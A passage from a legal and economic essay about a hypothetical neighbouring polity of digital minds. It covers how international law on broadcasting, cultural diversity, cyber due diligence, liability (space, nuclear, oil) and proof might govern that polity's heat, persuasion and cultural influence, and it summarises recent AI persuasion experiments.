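A small tax on electricity could cover the town's $90 million shortfall. If the polity bought its whole 10 gigawatts from the town's country, it would use 87.6 million megawatt-hours a year, so a tax of about $1 per megawatt-hour would be enough. For a country with ten million workers in the same position, the tax would have to be about $1,000 per megawatt-hour, many times the usual price of power. Even that might be affordable if digital minds were as efficient as the human brain, which Wiblin and Harris note runs on 20 watts.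 The tax would then be 2 cents an hour for each mind. The polity could avoid paying it by building its own power stations.

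## Cultural diffusion and influence on human minds

A digital polity that sells cheap accounting would presumably also sell novels, songs and conversation. If its minds ran a hundred times faster than human brains, a hundred of its novelists could write as much as 10,000 human novelists. People in the town might come to prefer these books, then their language, and eventually their outlook.

Anthropologists use the term *cultural diffusion* for the spread of ideas, tastes and practices from one society to another. Many societies got their alphabet, main religion and much of their cooking this way, though conquest often contributed. The law treats diffusion quite differently from propaganda, deception and coercion, but they can be hard to tell apart in practice.

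### Where diffusion stops

*Propaganda* is communication that a government or movement organises to change people's opinions for its own political ends. It can be accurate. Suppose the polity's government funds a news service in the town, and in the month before a vote on the heat limit, the service runs forty accurate stories about patients whom digital doctors have saved. These stories are propaganda because of their purpose. A local newspaper that ran the same stories out of conviction would be taking part in ordinary politics.

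*Deception* leads someone to believe something false. Imagine an emulated woman who writes to a widower in the town for five years. She never mentions that she is digital, and he never asks. Her affection and religious opinions are sincere, and he eventually converts to her faith. He was wrong about what she is, but her arguments were honest, so it is hard to say whether deception changed his mind.

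*Coercion* makes people worse off if they refuse. Suppose the polity's doctors work only in their own language because its medical vocabulary prevents mistakes. Parents in the town then have little choice about learning that language. The non-intervention rule would not apply, since the polity demands nothing of the town's government.

In the hardest case, the townspeople come to prefer the polity's art, language and values to their own over sixty years, without any government campaign, lies or pressure. The last theatre closes for lack of an audience, and later the last native speaker of the town's language dies. Something has been lost, but everyone chose freely, and it is hard to name anyone who was wronged.

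*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. The distinction works well for arguments but less well for a song, which gives no reasons. The polity might have tested ten thousand versions on emulated human listeners and released the one they couldn't stop playing. One possible test is whether the townspeople would still want the song if they knew how the polity had made it.

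The digital polity may be even more vulnerable to foreign influence than the human one. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with an exact copy of a digital mind could find its psychological weaknesses by experiment, then use them against every other copy.

### How states have treated ideas from abroad

In 1936 the League of Nations drew up a convention on the use of broadcasting in the cause of peace. It required each member to stop broadcasts from its territory that incited people to war, or to acts against another member's internal order or security. Members also had to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcasters knew or should have known were false.

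The convention is the closest thing in treaty law to a no-harm principle for ideas, because it places the duty on the state of origin. Under a similar treaty, the polity would have to stop a false report that the town's water was poisoned, but it would not have to restrict broadcasts of opera. Germany, Italy and Japan never joined the convention, and Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia left it in the 1980s.

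Governments argued over satellites that could send television straight into foreign homes. The Soviet Union and many developing countries wanted to require the receiving state's prior agreement, while the United States and most of its allies wanted information to flow freely. In December 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted a set of principles by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. Under these principles, a state planning such a service should notify the receiving states, consult any that ask, and begin only on the basis of agreements or arrangements with them.

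The principles are not binding, and they are weak evidence of customary law because the United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan, among others, voted against them. They also exempt unavoidable overspill, leaving it to the technical rules of the International Telecommunication Union. A polity 5 kilometres from the town could argue that overspill from its domestic programmes was unavoidable.

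UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions takes the opposite approach by focusing on what the receiving state may do. It passed by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. Governments may subsidise their own artists, reserve opportunities for domestic work and take special measures when a cultural expression is at risk of extinction. Other members must cooperate in helping a state in that position, but the convention doesn't oblige them to export less. If the polity joined, the town's country could ask it to help record the dying language but could not require it to stop singing.

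Members of the UNESCO convention must still respect human rights and meet their obligations under other treaties, including trade agreements. Since 1947, trade law has let countries reserve cinema time for national films. A dispute between the United States and China concerned broader restrictions. China allowed only approved, mostly state-owned companies to import foreign publications, recordings and films, although it had promised to open importing to other firms when it joined the WTO in 2001. It argued that it needed trusted importers to screen out material that would harm public morals, and cited UNESCO's declaration on cultural diversity.

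In December 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that China could invoke public morals to defend its restriction but had not shown that the restriction was necessary, because government officials could do the screening themselves. The United States had not challenged the censorship itself. So trade law might stop the town's country from giving a state company a monopoly on digital novels but still allow its officials to inspect every novel.

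Human rights law limits that inspection. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals, a list that does not include preserving a culture.

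The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar right to satellite dishes. In 1990 it ruled against Switzerland for refusing to let an electronics company receive Soviet television by satellite without Soviet consent. In 2008 it ruled against Sweden after a landlord evicted an Iraqi family for keeping a dish they used to watch programmes in Arabic and Farsi. The Swedish case shows that foreign broadcasts can also keep a minority's culture alive. The right to receive ideas belongs to the listeners, so the townspeople would have it even if the law did not treat the digital minds as persons.

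### Whether a state must police influence from its territory

If the town's government can't stop people from listening, it may try to hold the polity responsible for what its citizens send. Lawyers disagree about whether a state owes any due diligence over harmful digital activity. In 2015 a UN group of government experts said that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts with digital technology, but called this a voluntary norm. The 2017 edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, describes a binding duty. The duty covers operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences.

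Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, think this debate has focused too much on the label. General rules apply to new technology unless states agree otherwise, so a "patchwork" of existing duties already covers digital activity. These include the duty from Corfu Channel, the no-harm principle, and duties under human rights law and the law of armed conflict.

They argue that neither the Corfu Channel duty nor the no-harm principle is limited to physical harm. The Corfu Channel duty protects rights, and a state has a right to hold its own elections and set its own health policy. They note that the Trail Smelter tribunal, in a case on the no-harm principle, wrote of "injurious acts" in general and looked at precedents on weapons and the treatment of foreigners. They treat the International Law Commission's limit to physical effects as a mere convenience. On their reading,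 the principle could cover financial loss, damaged reputations, political consequences and disinformation during an election or an epidemic.

Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have rejected or questioned the idea that states have a binding duty of this kind. Critics add that governments at the UN have agreed only on a voluntary norm, that state practice is too limited to create customary law, and that scholars are proposing new law rather than describing existing law. Coco and de Souza Dias also attribute to Jensen and Watts the worry that a wider duty would lead to more countermeasures and litigation. They answer the sceptics by citing supportive statements from more than a dozen states, including France, Japan and Finland. Costa Rica holds that the duty covers cyber interference in elections, even by private groups, though it does not require states to monitor everything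 on their networks.

The Corfu Channel argument seems the stronger of the two. The International Court of Justice has developed the no-harm principle almost entirely in environmental cases, and the Commission's decision to narrow its topic for convenience doesn't show that customary law is wider. Coco and de Souza Dias also hold that a state breaches the principle only when it fails to compensate the victim. That view is hard to reconcile with the Court's ruling on Costa Rica's road, which found a breach without proof of significant harm.

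Their wide reading could also count changed votes as harm even when nobody's rights are violated. A novel that swings an election could then be harmful, and the polity's government might have to monitor its novelists. Coco and de Souza Dias avoid most of this problem by requiring preventive measures to respect human rights. In practice, their version of the law would oblige the polity to act against citizens who sent the town's voters false polling dates, but probably not against those who sent films.

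### What the persuasion experiments found

How much the town needs protection depends partly on how easily digital minds can change human ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

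| Human persuaders | Change in attitude against the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage apparently came from how much information it could provide. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also poor at detecting inaccuracy, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense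 that the persuader had made things up.

In the final experiment, people were asked to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

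People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for the single open conversation.

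This is good evidence against the fear that a slightly biased assistant will quietly remake people's politics within a few months. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. But cultural diffusion takes decades and involves many subjects at once, and people in the town would hear the same ideas from their friends as well as from machines. No experiment has measured this kind of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that real-world effects may depend on how often people talk with AI, which people in the town might do every day.

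Covert influence may work better on smaller choices, such as what to read, because few people have strong opinions about a novel they don't know. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the titles were sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people picked sponsored books. If the polity's assistants recommended the polity's own authors, what people in the town read could change long before the town's politics did.

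*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in arguing because they assumed an AI's position was fixed. If the townspeople came to know digital minds as neighbours who could be persuaded, they might resist their influence better.

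### Guardian AIs and protective interfaces

Bostrom and Shulman propose guardian AIs to help people evaluate what other AIs tell them, and special interfaces to limit exposure to propaganda. They also suggest laws against AI deceit in some areas of life, and restrictions on the most persuasive systems until better defences exist.

Some experiments support simple versions of these ideas. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning and found that it helped. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a plain label saying the speaker is an AI does little, but that showing people the chatbot's aim and exact instructions weakened its influence by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. An agreement between the town and the polity could require that kind of disclosure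 from anyone paid to persuade. It would not help with independent minds, who have no instructions to disclose.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could move belief substantially in either direction, but a later correction reversed the harm. Telling the AI to give only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. A guardian that checked facts might therefore do a lot of good.

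The results on speed suggest a simple interface that limits digital speakers to about fifty words every 90 seconds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, this limit removed the AI's advantage without censoring any opinion, but participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100.

The main difficulty is knowing whether to trust the guardian. Bostrom and Shulman concede that people would struggle to verify that an advanced AI is honest, and that wider society might not believe the experts who managed to. They hope for chains of trust, in which each person relies on some authority able to check an AI, and the separately checked AIs agree with one another. This could work if the town's country had such experts. If it had to buy its guardians from the polity, they would give the polity a way to influence their owners all day. Popularity would be a poor guide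 to honesty, because Costello and colleagues found that participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked them.

A guardian that residents choose raises no problem under the right to receive information. A compulsory filter would have to pass the necessity test, and the availability of voluntary guardians would be an argument that it fails. Neither would do much about the hardest case, which is influence through good art, such as an opera, because screening for lies would not block it.

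### Whether protecting a culture confines its members

Liberals object that a government can keep a culture alive only by limiting what its members do. Residents who prefer the polity's novels would have to read something else, and children taught only in the town's language would lose the chance to work with digital minds. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that cultures have always developed by mixing and changing, so preserving one artificially cuts it off from the process that made it.

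The UN Human Rights Committee ruled on a similar dispute in 1993. Quebec, a French-speaking province surrounded by English speakers, had banned outdoor commercial signs in any language but French. The Committee found that the ban violated shopkeepers' freedom of expression and was not necessary to protect French, since Quebec could have required signs in both languages. By the same reasoning, the town could require its own language on every shopfront but could not ban the polity's.

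Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, gives the best-known liberal reply in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argues that people need a culture to be free, because it supplies the options they choose among and makes those options meaningful. He therefore accepts measures that protect a minority from the decisions of a larger society, such as limits on outsiders buying its land, but rejects measures that stop the minority's members from questioning or leaving its traditions. On this view, the town could fund its theatre, run its public services in its own language and refuse to sell its only broadcaster to the polity, while leaving residents free to read what they like.

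Another reply is that free choices can add up to a result that nobody wanted. Suppose the town's language is worth 10 to each person when everyone speaks it, and proportionally less as people stop using it, while the polity's language is always worth 6. If fewer than 60 per cent still speak the town's language, perhaps because the hospital changed languages, each remaining speaker gains by switching, and each switch makes the language less useful to the rest. Eventually everyone has 6 instead of 10. A school subsidy that kept the share above 60 per cent would serve the residents' own preferences without confining anyone.

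Neither reply fully covers the hardest case, in which the polity's language is worth 12 and people gain by switching even while all their neighbours still speak the old one. The polity's culture would also give them options to choose among, so on Kymlicka's account they might have lost little that matters to freedom. That depends on whether the new culture suits human lives. Minds that can restore themselves from last night's copy may write well about many things but say little that is relevant to people who are going to die.

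The strongest remaining reason for protection is that later generations might want the old culture back. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove people's desire to reverse them. The town could follow that advice without restricting anyone by paying for recordings, dictionaries and a few fluent teachers. Hebrew returned to everyday speech after many centuries, but people had kept reading, writing and praying in it throughout.

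## Who pays when harm occurs despite reasonable care

The town would have to pay for its own dictionaries and language teachers, because the neighbouring polity owes it nothing for writing better novels. The town might get no compensation for physical harm either. Suppose the polity has studied the winds, warned the town and built ponds to store its own heat overnight. One still night in August a well-maintained pump fails, the town becomes four degrees hotter, and several elderly people die. The polity took reasonable care, so it breached no duty, and customary law probably gives the families no claim.

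Pemmaraju recounts an early attempt to close this gap. Julio Barboza, who led the International Law Commission's work on the subject from 1985 to 1996, first proposed that states should be strictly liable, but opponents objected that the activities were lawful. He then suggested that a state should be liable only for its own lack of care, while the *operator*, whoever controls the activity, would pay for damage that was nobody's fault. The Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss take a similar approach. They are recommendations, and the Commission took no position on how far they reflect customary international law. It said that states had accepted strict liability for themselves essentially only in outer space.

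### When a satellite falls

Under the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* (1972), the launching state is "absolutely liable", without a cap, for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The state can reduce its liability only by proving that the claimant's side caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence, and it loses that defence if its own activity broke international law. The payment must put victims in the position they would have been in without the damage. When two states' satellites collide in orbit, however, a state pays only if it was at fault.

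Canada made the first claim of this kind after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canadian territory in January 1978. The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) describes a search that lasted, with a break, until October. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally. Canada spent nearly C$14 million and claimed C$6,041,174.70. Schwartz and Berlin explain in *After the Fall* (1982) that Canada left out the cost of staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and asked for no interest. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without expressly admitting liability.

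Canada argued that the satellite's debris had made land unfit for use and that this counted as damage to property, though it did not claim that the satellite had hurt anyone or broken anything. It sought the cost of finding, removing and testing the debris. Some of these costs look like the investigation costs that the Trail Smelter tribunal refused to award, but the two governments settled, so no tribunal decided whether the convention covers them. Canada also argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty merely by arriving, which Schwartz and Berlin consider an extremely weak claim. By their reasoning, the town would need to show that the polity's warm air had done some harm.

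These rules might one day apply to digital minds directly. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) reports that SpaceX has proposed a million solar-powered satellites for computing. If a digital polity lived on such satellites and one fell on the town, the town's country could claim compensation from any state that had launched it, procured the launch or provided the launch site. The convention doesn't end that liability when the inhabitants become independent, so a human state could have to keep paying for damage from the satellites of a polity it no longer governed.

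### Nuclear plants and oil tankers

Treaties make a private party pay first for harm from most dangerous activities on land and at sea. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) traces the nuclear version to the 1950s, when American companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could cost more than they owned. Congress responded in 1957 with a law that combined private insurance with a federal guarantee. In Western Europe, the Paris Convention of 1960 makes a plant's operator pay regardless of fault, and generally bars victims from suing anyone else, such as the firm that sold a faulty valve. Under this rule, called *channelling*, victims know whom to sue and only one company needs to buy insurance.

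Oil spill treaties channel liability to the shipowner. When the damage exceeds the owner's limit, an international fund pays additional compensation, using contributions from companies that receive oil by sea, so those who profit from the oil share the cost of spills. A fund for digital spillovers could work the same way, with contributions from the human firms that buy the polity's cheap services. The town's government could compel those firms to pay even if it could not compel the polity.

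| Activity | Who pays, and up to what limit | Main defences | Damage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space objects that hit the ground | The launching state, without limit | The claimant's gross negligence or intent | Death, injury, property |
| Nuclear plants under the Paris Convention | Operator's insurance (at least €700 million), the plant's state (€500 million), then all members together (€300 million) | Armed conflict | Death, injury, property, some lost income, restoring the environment |
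| Oil tankers | The shipowner (up to about $125 million), then the fund (about $285 million in total, or $1 billion in states that pay for extra cover) | Armed conflict; for the owner, also exceptional natural disasters and sabotage | Property, clean-up, lost profits, reasonable restoration |
| Hazardous activities under the 2006 principles | The operator, with insurance and funds; states may set a limit | States may allow some, if victims still get prompt and adequate payment | Death, injury, property including cultural heritage, the environment, emergency measures |

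The Paris Convention contains an exception for armed conflict, which the International Law Commission lists in its commentary, though Tran writes that the convention allows none. Claims expire after ten years for property damage and thirty for injury.

A treaty helps only victims whose countries have joined it. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the two main nuclear conventions when its reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to the foreign farmers whose produce the fallout contaminated.

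Under the 2006 principles, every state should ensure that victims can be compensated, though not necessarily out of its own budget. It should make operators liable without proof of fault, require them to carry insurance, set up industry funds where appropriate and find more money if these measures fall short. Compensation must be "adequate". It can be less than full, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate to the loss.

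A polity would probably argue that it should pay only for harm it causes through carelessness. Under the principles, any activity that risks significant harm is hazardous, and producing 10 gigawatts of waste heat plainly does. But the commentary says that fault may be the better test for activities that are "not dangerous" and still carry such a risk, and the polity could say that running a computer is one of them. I think the Commission's own reasons for strict liability give the town the better argument. Outsiders struggle to prove fault in a complex technology whose workings the industry keeps secret, and the case for strict liability is stronger when one side introduced the risk unilaterally. Both reasons apply especially strongly to people living beside minds that understand their own machines far better than any human does.

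Insurance works for rare losses, such as those from the failed pump or a reservoir that might burst, because an insurer can spread them over many years and customers. But heat warms the town every still night, so a premium to cover it would equal the damage plus the insurer's costs. A regular payment per degree of warming would be simpler, though the principles would not require one below the threshold of significant harm.

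### How much activity there should be

Strict liability compensates victims. As the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980, it also affects how much of an activity people undertake, which a duty of care mostly does not.

Suppose an operator can run up to four units of some activity, worth 12, 9, 6 and 3 to it. For each unit, proper care costs 2 and reduces the harm to the neighbours from 10 to 5, so care is worthwhile.

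| Unit | Value to the operator | Profit if only care is required | Profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −4 |

If the law requires only care, the operator runs all four units. Together they are worth 30, cost 8 in care and cause 20 in harm, which leaves a net gain of 2. An operator who must also pay for the harm stops after two units. Those are worth 21, cost 4 in care and cause 10 in harm, which leaves a net gain of 7. The last two units do more harm than good even when the operator takes full care.

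This flaw may be tolerable in a human industry that grows by 3 per cent a year, because governments have decades to notice and negotiate. A digital polity that doubled its activity every year would increase its harm from 20 to 640 in five years, even if it took reasonable care throughout. Under strict liability it would have to pay for all 640, so it would expand only where the new activity was worth more than the damage.

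Due diligence could be read to require a government to refuse to authorise the third unit, since the required care rises with the seriousness of the harm. But in the leading cases, courts and tribunals have examined how states assessed and supervised their projects, not whether the last unit of activity was worth having. The Commission also lets the state of origin go ahead if consultation fails. Only the law of shared rivers limits the amount of activity directly, by giving each side a share.

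Caps on compensation weaken the effect of strict liability. Suppose the operator never has to pay more than 3 a unit in compensation. With proper care, each unit costs it 5 (2 for care and 3 for compensation), so it still profits from running the third unit, which does more harm than good. It could also skip the care and pay only 3. Most liability treaties lift the cap when the operator was at fault, which restores the incentive to take care, but the operator still runs the third unit. The International Law Commission accepts that a very low cap could become "a licence to pollute".

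Strict liability can also make victims careless. Suppose the town could avoid each unit's harm of 5 by spending 1 on air conditioning. If it collects 5 regardless, it has no reason to install any, and the operator stops after two units because the third would earn only 4. If the town can recover only the cost of the air conditioning, the operator runs the third unit at a profit of 3 and the town is no worse off. International law tends to favour limiting recovery in this way. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice observed that a state that fails to limit its own damage could not claim for the part it might have avoided.

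### Coase and the salt in the Rhine

The air conditioning example shows that the polluter is not always the one who can prevent harm most cheaply. The economist Ronald Coase went further in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), arguing that both sides cause a conflict over use. Heat harms the town only because people live there, and stopping the heat would harm the polity. A court that protects one side therefore harms the other, so it should ask which harm is worse.

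Coase also showed that, if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would reach the same level of activity whichever of them held the legal right. In the earlier example without the air conditioning, if the polity has the right to run all four units, the third brings it a profit of 4 and costs the town 5, so the town can pay it between 4 and 5 to stop running that unit. The town can likewise pay between 1 and 5 to stop the fourth. The polity then runs two units, as it would under strict liability.

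The two rules divide the cost very differently, though. Under strict liability, the polity pays the town 10. If the polity has the right to run, the town suffers harm of 10 from the first two units and pays at least another 5 to prevent the others. The town may be unable to raise that money if its residents have already lost their wages to cheap digital labour.

In the 1970s, state-owned potash mines in Alsace were dumping waste salt into the Rhine. Downstream, the salt damaged Dutch greenhouse crops and raised the cost of drinking water. In December 1976 France, West Germany, Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed an agreement to reduce the salt. France and West Germany would each pay 30 per cent of the cost and Switzerland 6 per cent. The Netherlands, the main victim, agreed to pay the largest share, 34 per cent.

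This is partly what Coase would lead us to expect. The Dutch could not make France stop, and cleaner water was worth paying for. But the transaction costs were considerable. People in Alsace objected to the plan to inject the salt underground, and the agreement came into force only in 1985. In 1991 the states agreed that the mines would instead store salt on land when the river was too salty. Meanwhile, Dutch growers had sued the mines. Three days before the governments signed the agreement, the European Court of Justice ruled that the growers could sue where the damage occurred, and in 1988 the Dutch Supreme Court found the mines liable. So Dutch taxpayers were helping to pay for the clean-up while Dutch courts held the polluter responsible.

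The *polluter-pays principle* would have produced a different agreement. It began as a policy to stop governments from distorting trade by paying companies' pollution-control costs, which companies were meant to include in their prices. The Rio Declaration says that the polluter should bear the cost "in principle", with regard to the public interest. The Netherlands relied on the principle when it later arbitrated with France over the Rhine accounts. The tribunal held in 2004 that the principle was important in treaties but not part of general international law, as the International Law Commission records. States have also departed from it when the victims were richer than the polluter. For example, Western European governments paid to make Eastern European nuclear plants safer.

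Between the town and a growing polity, the polluter should nevertheless pay, because this removes an incentive that Coase's example leaves out. He compares two existing uses, but a polity that could collect money for not running a unit would have a reason to plan more units. Ten extra units worth 3 each would earn it a profit of 10 if it ran them, but the town might pay up to 50 to prevent them. A society that can copy its members could keep planning units and offering not to run them indefinitely.

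Schwartz and Berlin add an argument from sovereignty. Within one country, a court can let one person harm another for the public good because both belong to a community that shares some idea of what that good is. Separate states have no such agreed standard, and nobody can expect a state to sacrifice its people or territory without compensation. This argument seems even more persuasive when one side is human and the other digital.

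### Who was there first

Courts have not usually treated it as a complete defence that the complainant moved next to the source of the harm, as some of the town moved next to the polity. In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), which Coase discusses, a London confectioner had used noisy machinery for over twenty years before the doctor next door built a consulting room against the wall, and the doctor still won. In a 1972 Arizona case, a developer had built a retirement community towards an existing cattle feedlot. The court ordered the feedlot to move because thousands of residents could not live with the smell, but made the developer pay for the move.

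The Arizona solution would suit a town that built a nursing home on the border after the polity had started running. It would help less with the polity's other complaints, because the town was there before the polity released most of its heat. If the polity doubles its number of machines every year, half of them are always less than a year old. Being there first could reasonably protect the polity only for the amount of heat it was releasing when the nursing home opened.

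A strict first-come, first-served rule would also reward whoever builds fastest. Minds that run a hundred times faster than people could occupy most of the empty places before a human planning committee could meet.

### Tran's comparison of compensation schemes

Tran applies these older regimes to AI that harms people in other countries, comparing nuclear liability with financial rescues and with schemes that compensated people for COVID-19 vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove that a manufacturer was at fault. Tran identifies four useful elements: strict liability, shared compensation funds, channelling and international pooling of risk. Seeing little chance that rival states would agree on a specific institution, Tran does not propose one.

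Tran gives two main reasons for caution. Vaccines are a public good, whereas companies develop AI largely for profit, so public money could leave taxpayers with the losses and shareholders with the gains. The "operator" of an AI system is also hard to identify. For example, an American company may release a model that a small firm in Southeast Asia adapts into a medical chatbot. The small firm is easier to identify but could never pay for a disaster.

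Liability would be easier to channel to a digital polity. It would have one government, known territory and meters on its power lines, so it would resemble a nuclear plant more than a supply chain. If it shared its income among its members, there would also be less worry about private profit and public loss. Pooling might be harder, however, because insurers need many risks that don't all go wrong at once, and a dozen polities running copies of the same minds on the same chips could fail on the same day. Insurers would also have no long record of claims for setting premiums.

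The paper is most useful as a guide to these choices. It is less convincing where it lists "cultural erosion" with delayed radiation injuries as a slow harm that a compensation system would have to handle. A person with cancer has a diagnosis, medical bills and lost earnings, but Tran doesn't say who would claim for cultural erosion or how anyone would work out the amount.

### Losses that money may not repair

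None of the regimes above would pay an accountant whose clients had left for cheaper digital competitors, since the loss has no physical cause. If the polity's heat ruined a farmer's field, the farmer could claim compensation but might still lose a livelihood. Suppose the farmer receives $400,000, enough to buy a similar field today. If the polity's growth doubled land prices every year, the same money would buy an eighth of a field three years later. Delay would increase the shortfall, and the litigation over the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker that broke up off Brittany in 1978, took 13 years. The two sides could avoid this loss of value by agreeing on payment in land, electricity or a share of the polity's output.

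Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, argues that fair market value, a usual method of valuation, measures what an asset is worth rather than the whole injury to the person who lost it. The Commission was discussing compensation for wrongful acts, where the victim's claim is usually stronger than when nobody was at fault. Even for wrongful acts, one state generally can't recover money from another for the affront of having its rights violated. By contrast, human rights courts regularly compensate individuals for suffering and for changes in how they live.

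Oyarzábal also supports a safeguard against awards large enough to cripple the state that has to pay, which might protect the humans. If the polity's minds used 20 watts each, as a human brain does, 10 gigawatts would support 500 million of them. At $8 an hour, an accident in the town's country that stopped them all for 24 hours would cost them $96 billion in earnings, more than fifty times the nuclear limit of €1.5 billion. The town's government might therefore want a cap, even though caps also let polluters pollute too much.

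Money is an even poorer remedy for cultural harm. The 2006 principles cover damage to cultural property such as monuments and historic buildings, but the International Law Commission concedes that any valuation will be somewhat arbitrary. A language or a way of life isn't property, so it falls outside this category. In the *Amoco Cadiz* case, an American court refused to compensate Breton communes for their lost enjoyment of the coast. It also refused to compensate them for damage to their image, because hotels and restaurants were already claiming for lost tourist business.

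The people of Enewetak, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, come closest to having made such a claim. The United States moved them off in 1947 and then carried out 43 nuclear tests there. When they returned in 1980, they could use only 815 of the original 1,919 acres, and the tests had vaporised about 154. A claims tribunal considered payment for the lost use of the land, for restoring it and for the hardships of 33 years away. It set amounts for removing and replanting soil, but no payment could give those who grew up elsewhere a childhood on the atoll. The tribunal's fund could pay only a small fraction of the award.

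A loss that courts leave out has the same effect as a cap. If each unit of activity does harm of 5, but 2 of that is cultural damage that no court will price, the operator pays 3 and runs the third unit. For a few irreplaceable things, such as a burial ground or the valley where the last speakers of a language live, the town would do better with a right to refuse the harm than with a right to payment afterwards. The town would have to negotiate a short list of such things, because a right to refuse everything would be the veto that the Lake Lanoux tribunal denied Spain.

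## Who must prove what

Suppose the town's country claims compensation for the people who died on that still August night, and the polity replies that most of the heat came from the town's own air conditioners. Suppose also that no measurement can show where most of the heat came from. Whether the families get anything then depends on the rules of proof.

### Burden, evidence and standard

The *burden of proof* determines who loses if a fact remains unproved. If the town has the burden, its claim fails if the source of the warm air remains in doubt. The duty to *produce evidence* can fall on the other party, so a tribunal could order the polity to hand over its power records and still rule against the town if they didn't establish the source. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be. *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) explains that a party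 discharges its burden by meeting that standard.

The burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is high. If a claimant has to show only that its case is more likely than not, moving the burden to the other side changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the standard is 75 per cent, a town with the burden wins only when the probability that the polity caused the deaths is above 75 per cent. If the polity has the burden, it must show with 75 per cent confidence that it did not cause them, so the town wins whenever that probability is above 25 per cent. The burden therefore decides every case in which the probability is between 25 and 75 per cent.

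### What a claimant has to show

In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice (2010) restated the usual rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. The rule applies to both sides, so the town would have to prove that the polity's heat reached its streets, and the polity would have to prove any claim that it had warned the town in time.

Argentina lost several of its claims against Uruguay for lack of proof. For instance, it offered no evidence for its claim that eucalyptus plantations supplying one of the mills were damaging the river.

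How much a claimant has to prove also depends on what it asks for. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court said that a state can be in breach even if its conduct caused no harm. Compensation, however, requires proof of damage and a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. Some participants had argued that such a link could never be proved for climate change, and others had asked the Court to presume one. The Court rejected both positions. As at Trail, the amount of damage needs less proof than its cause, and in exceptional cases the Court can award a lump sum within the range the evidence supports.

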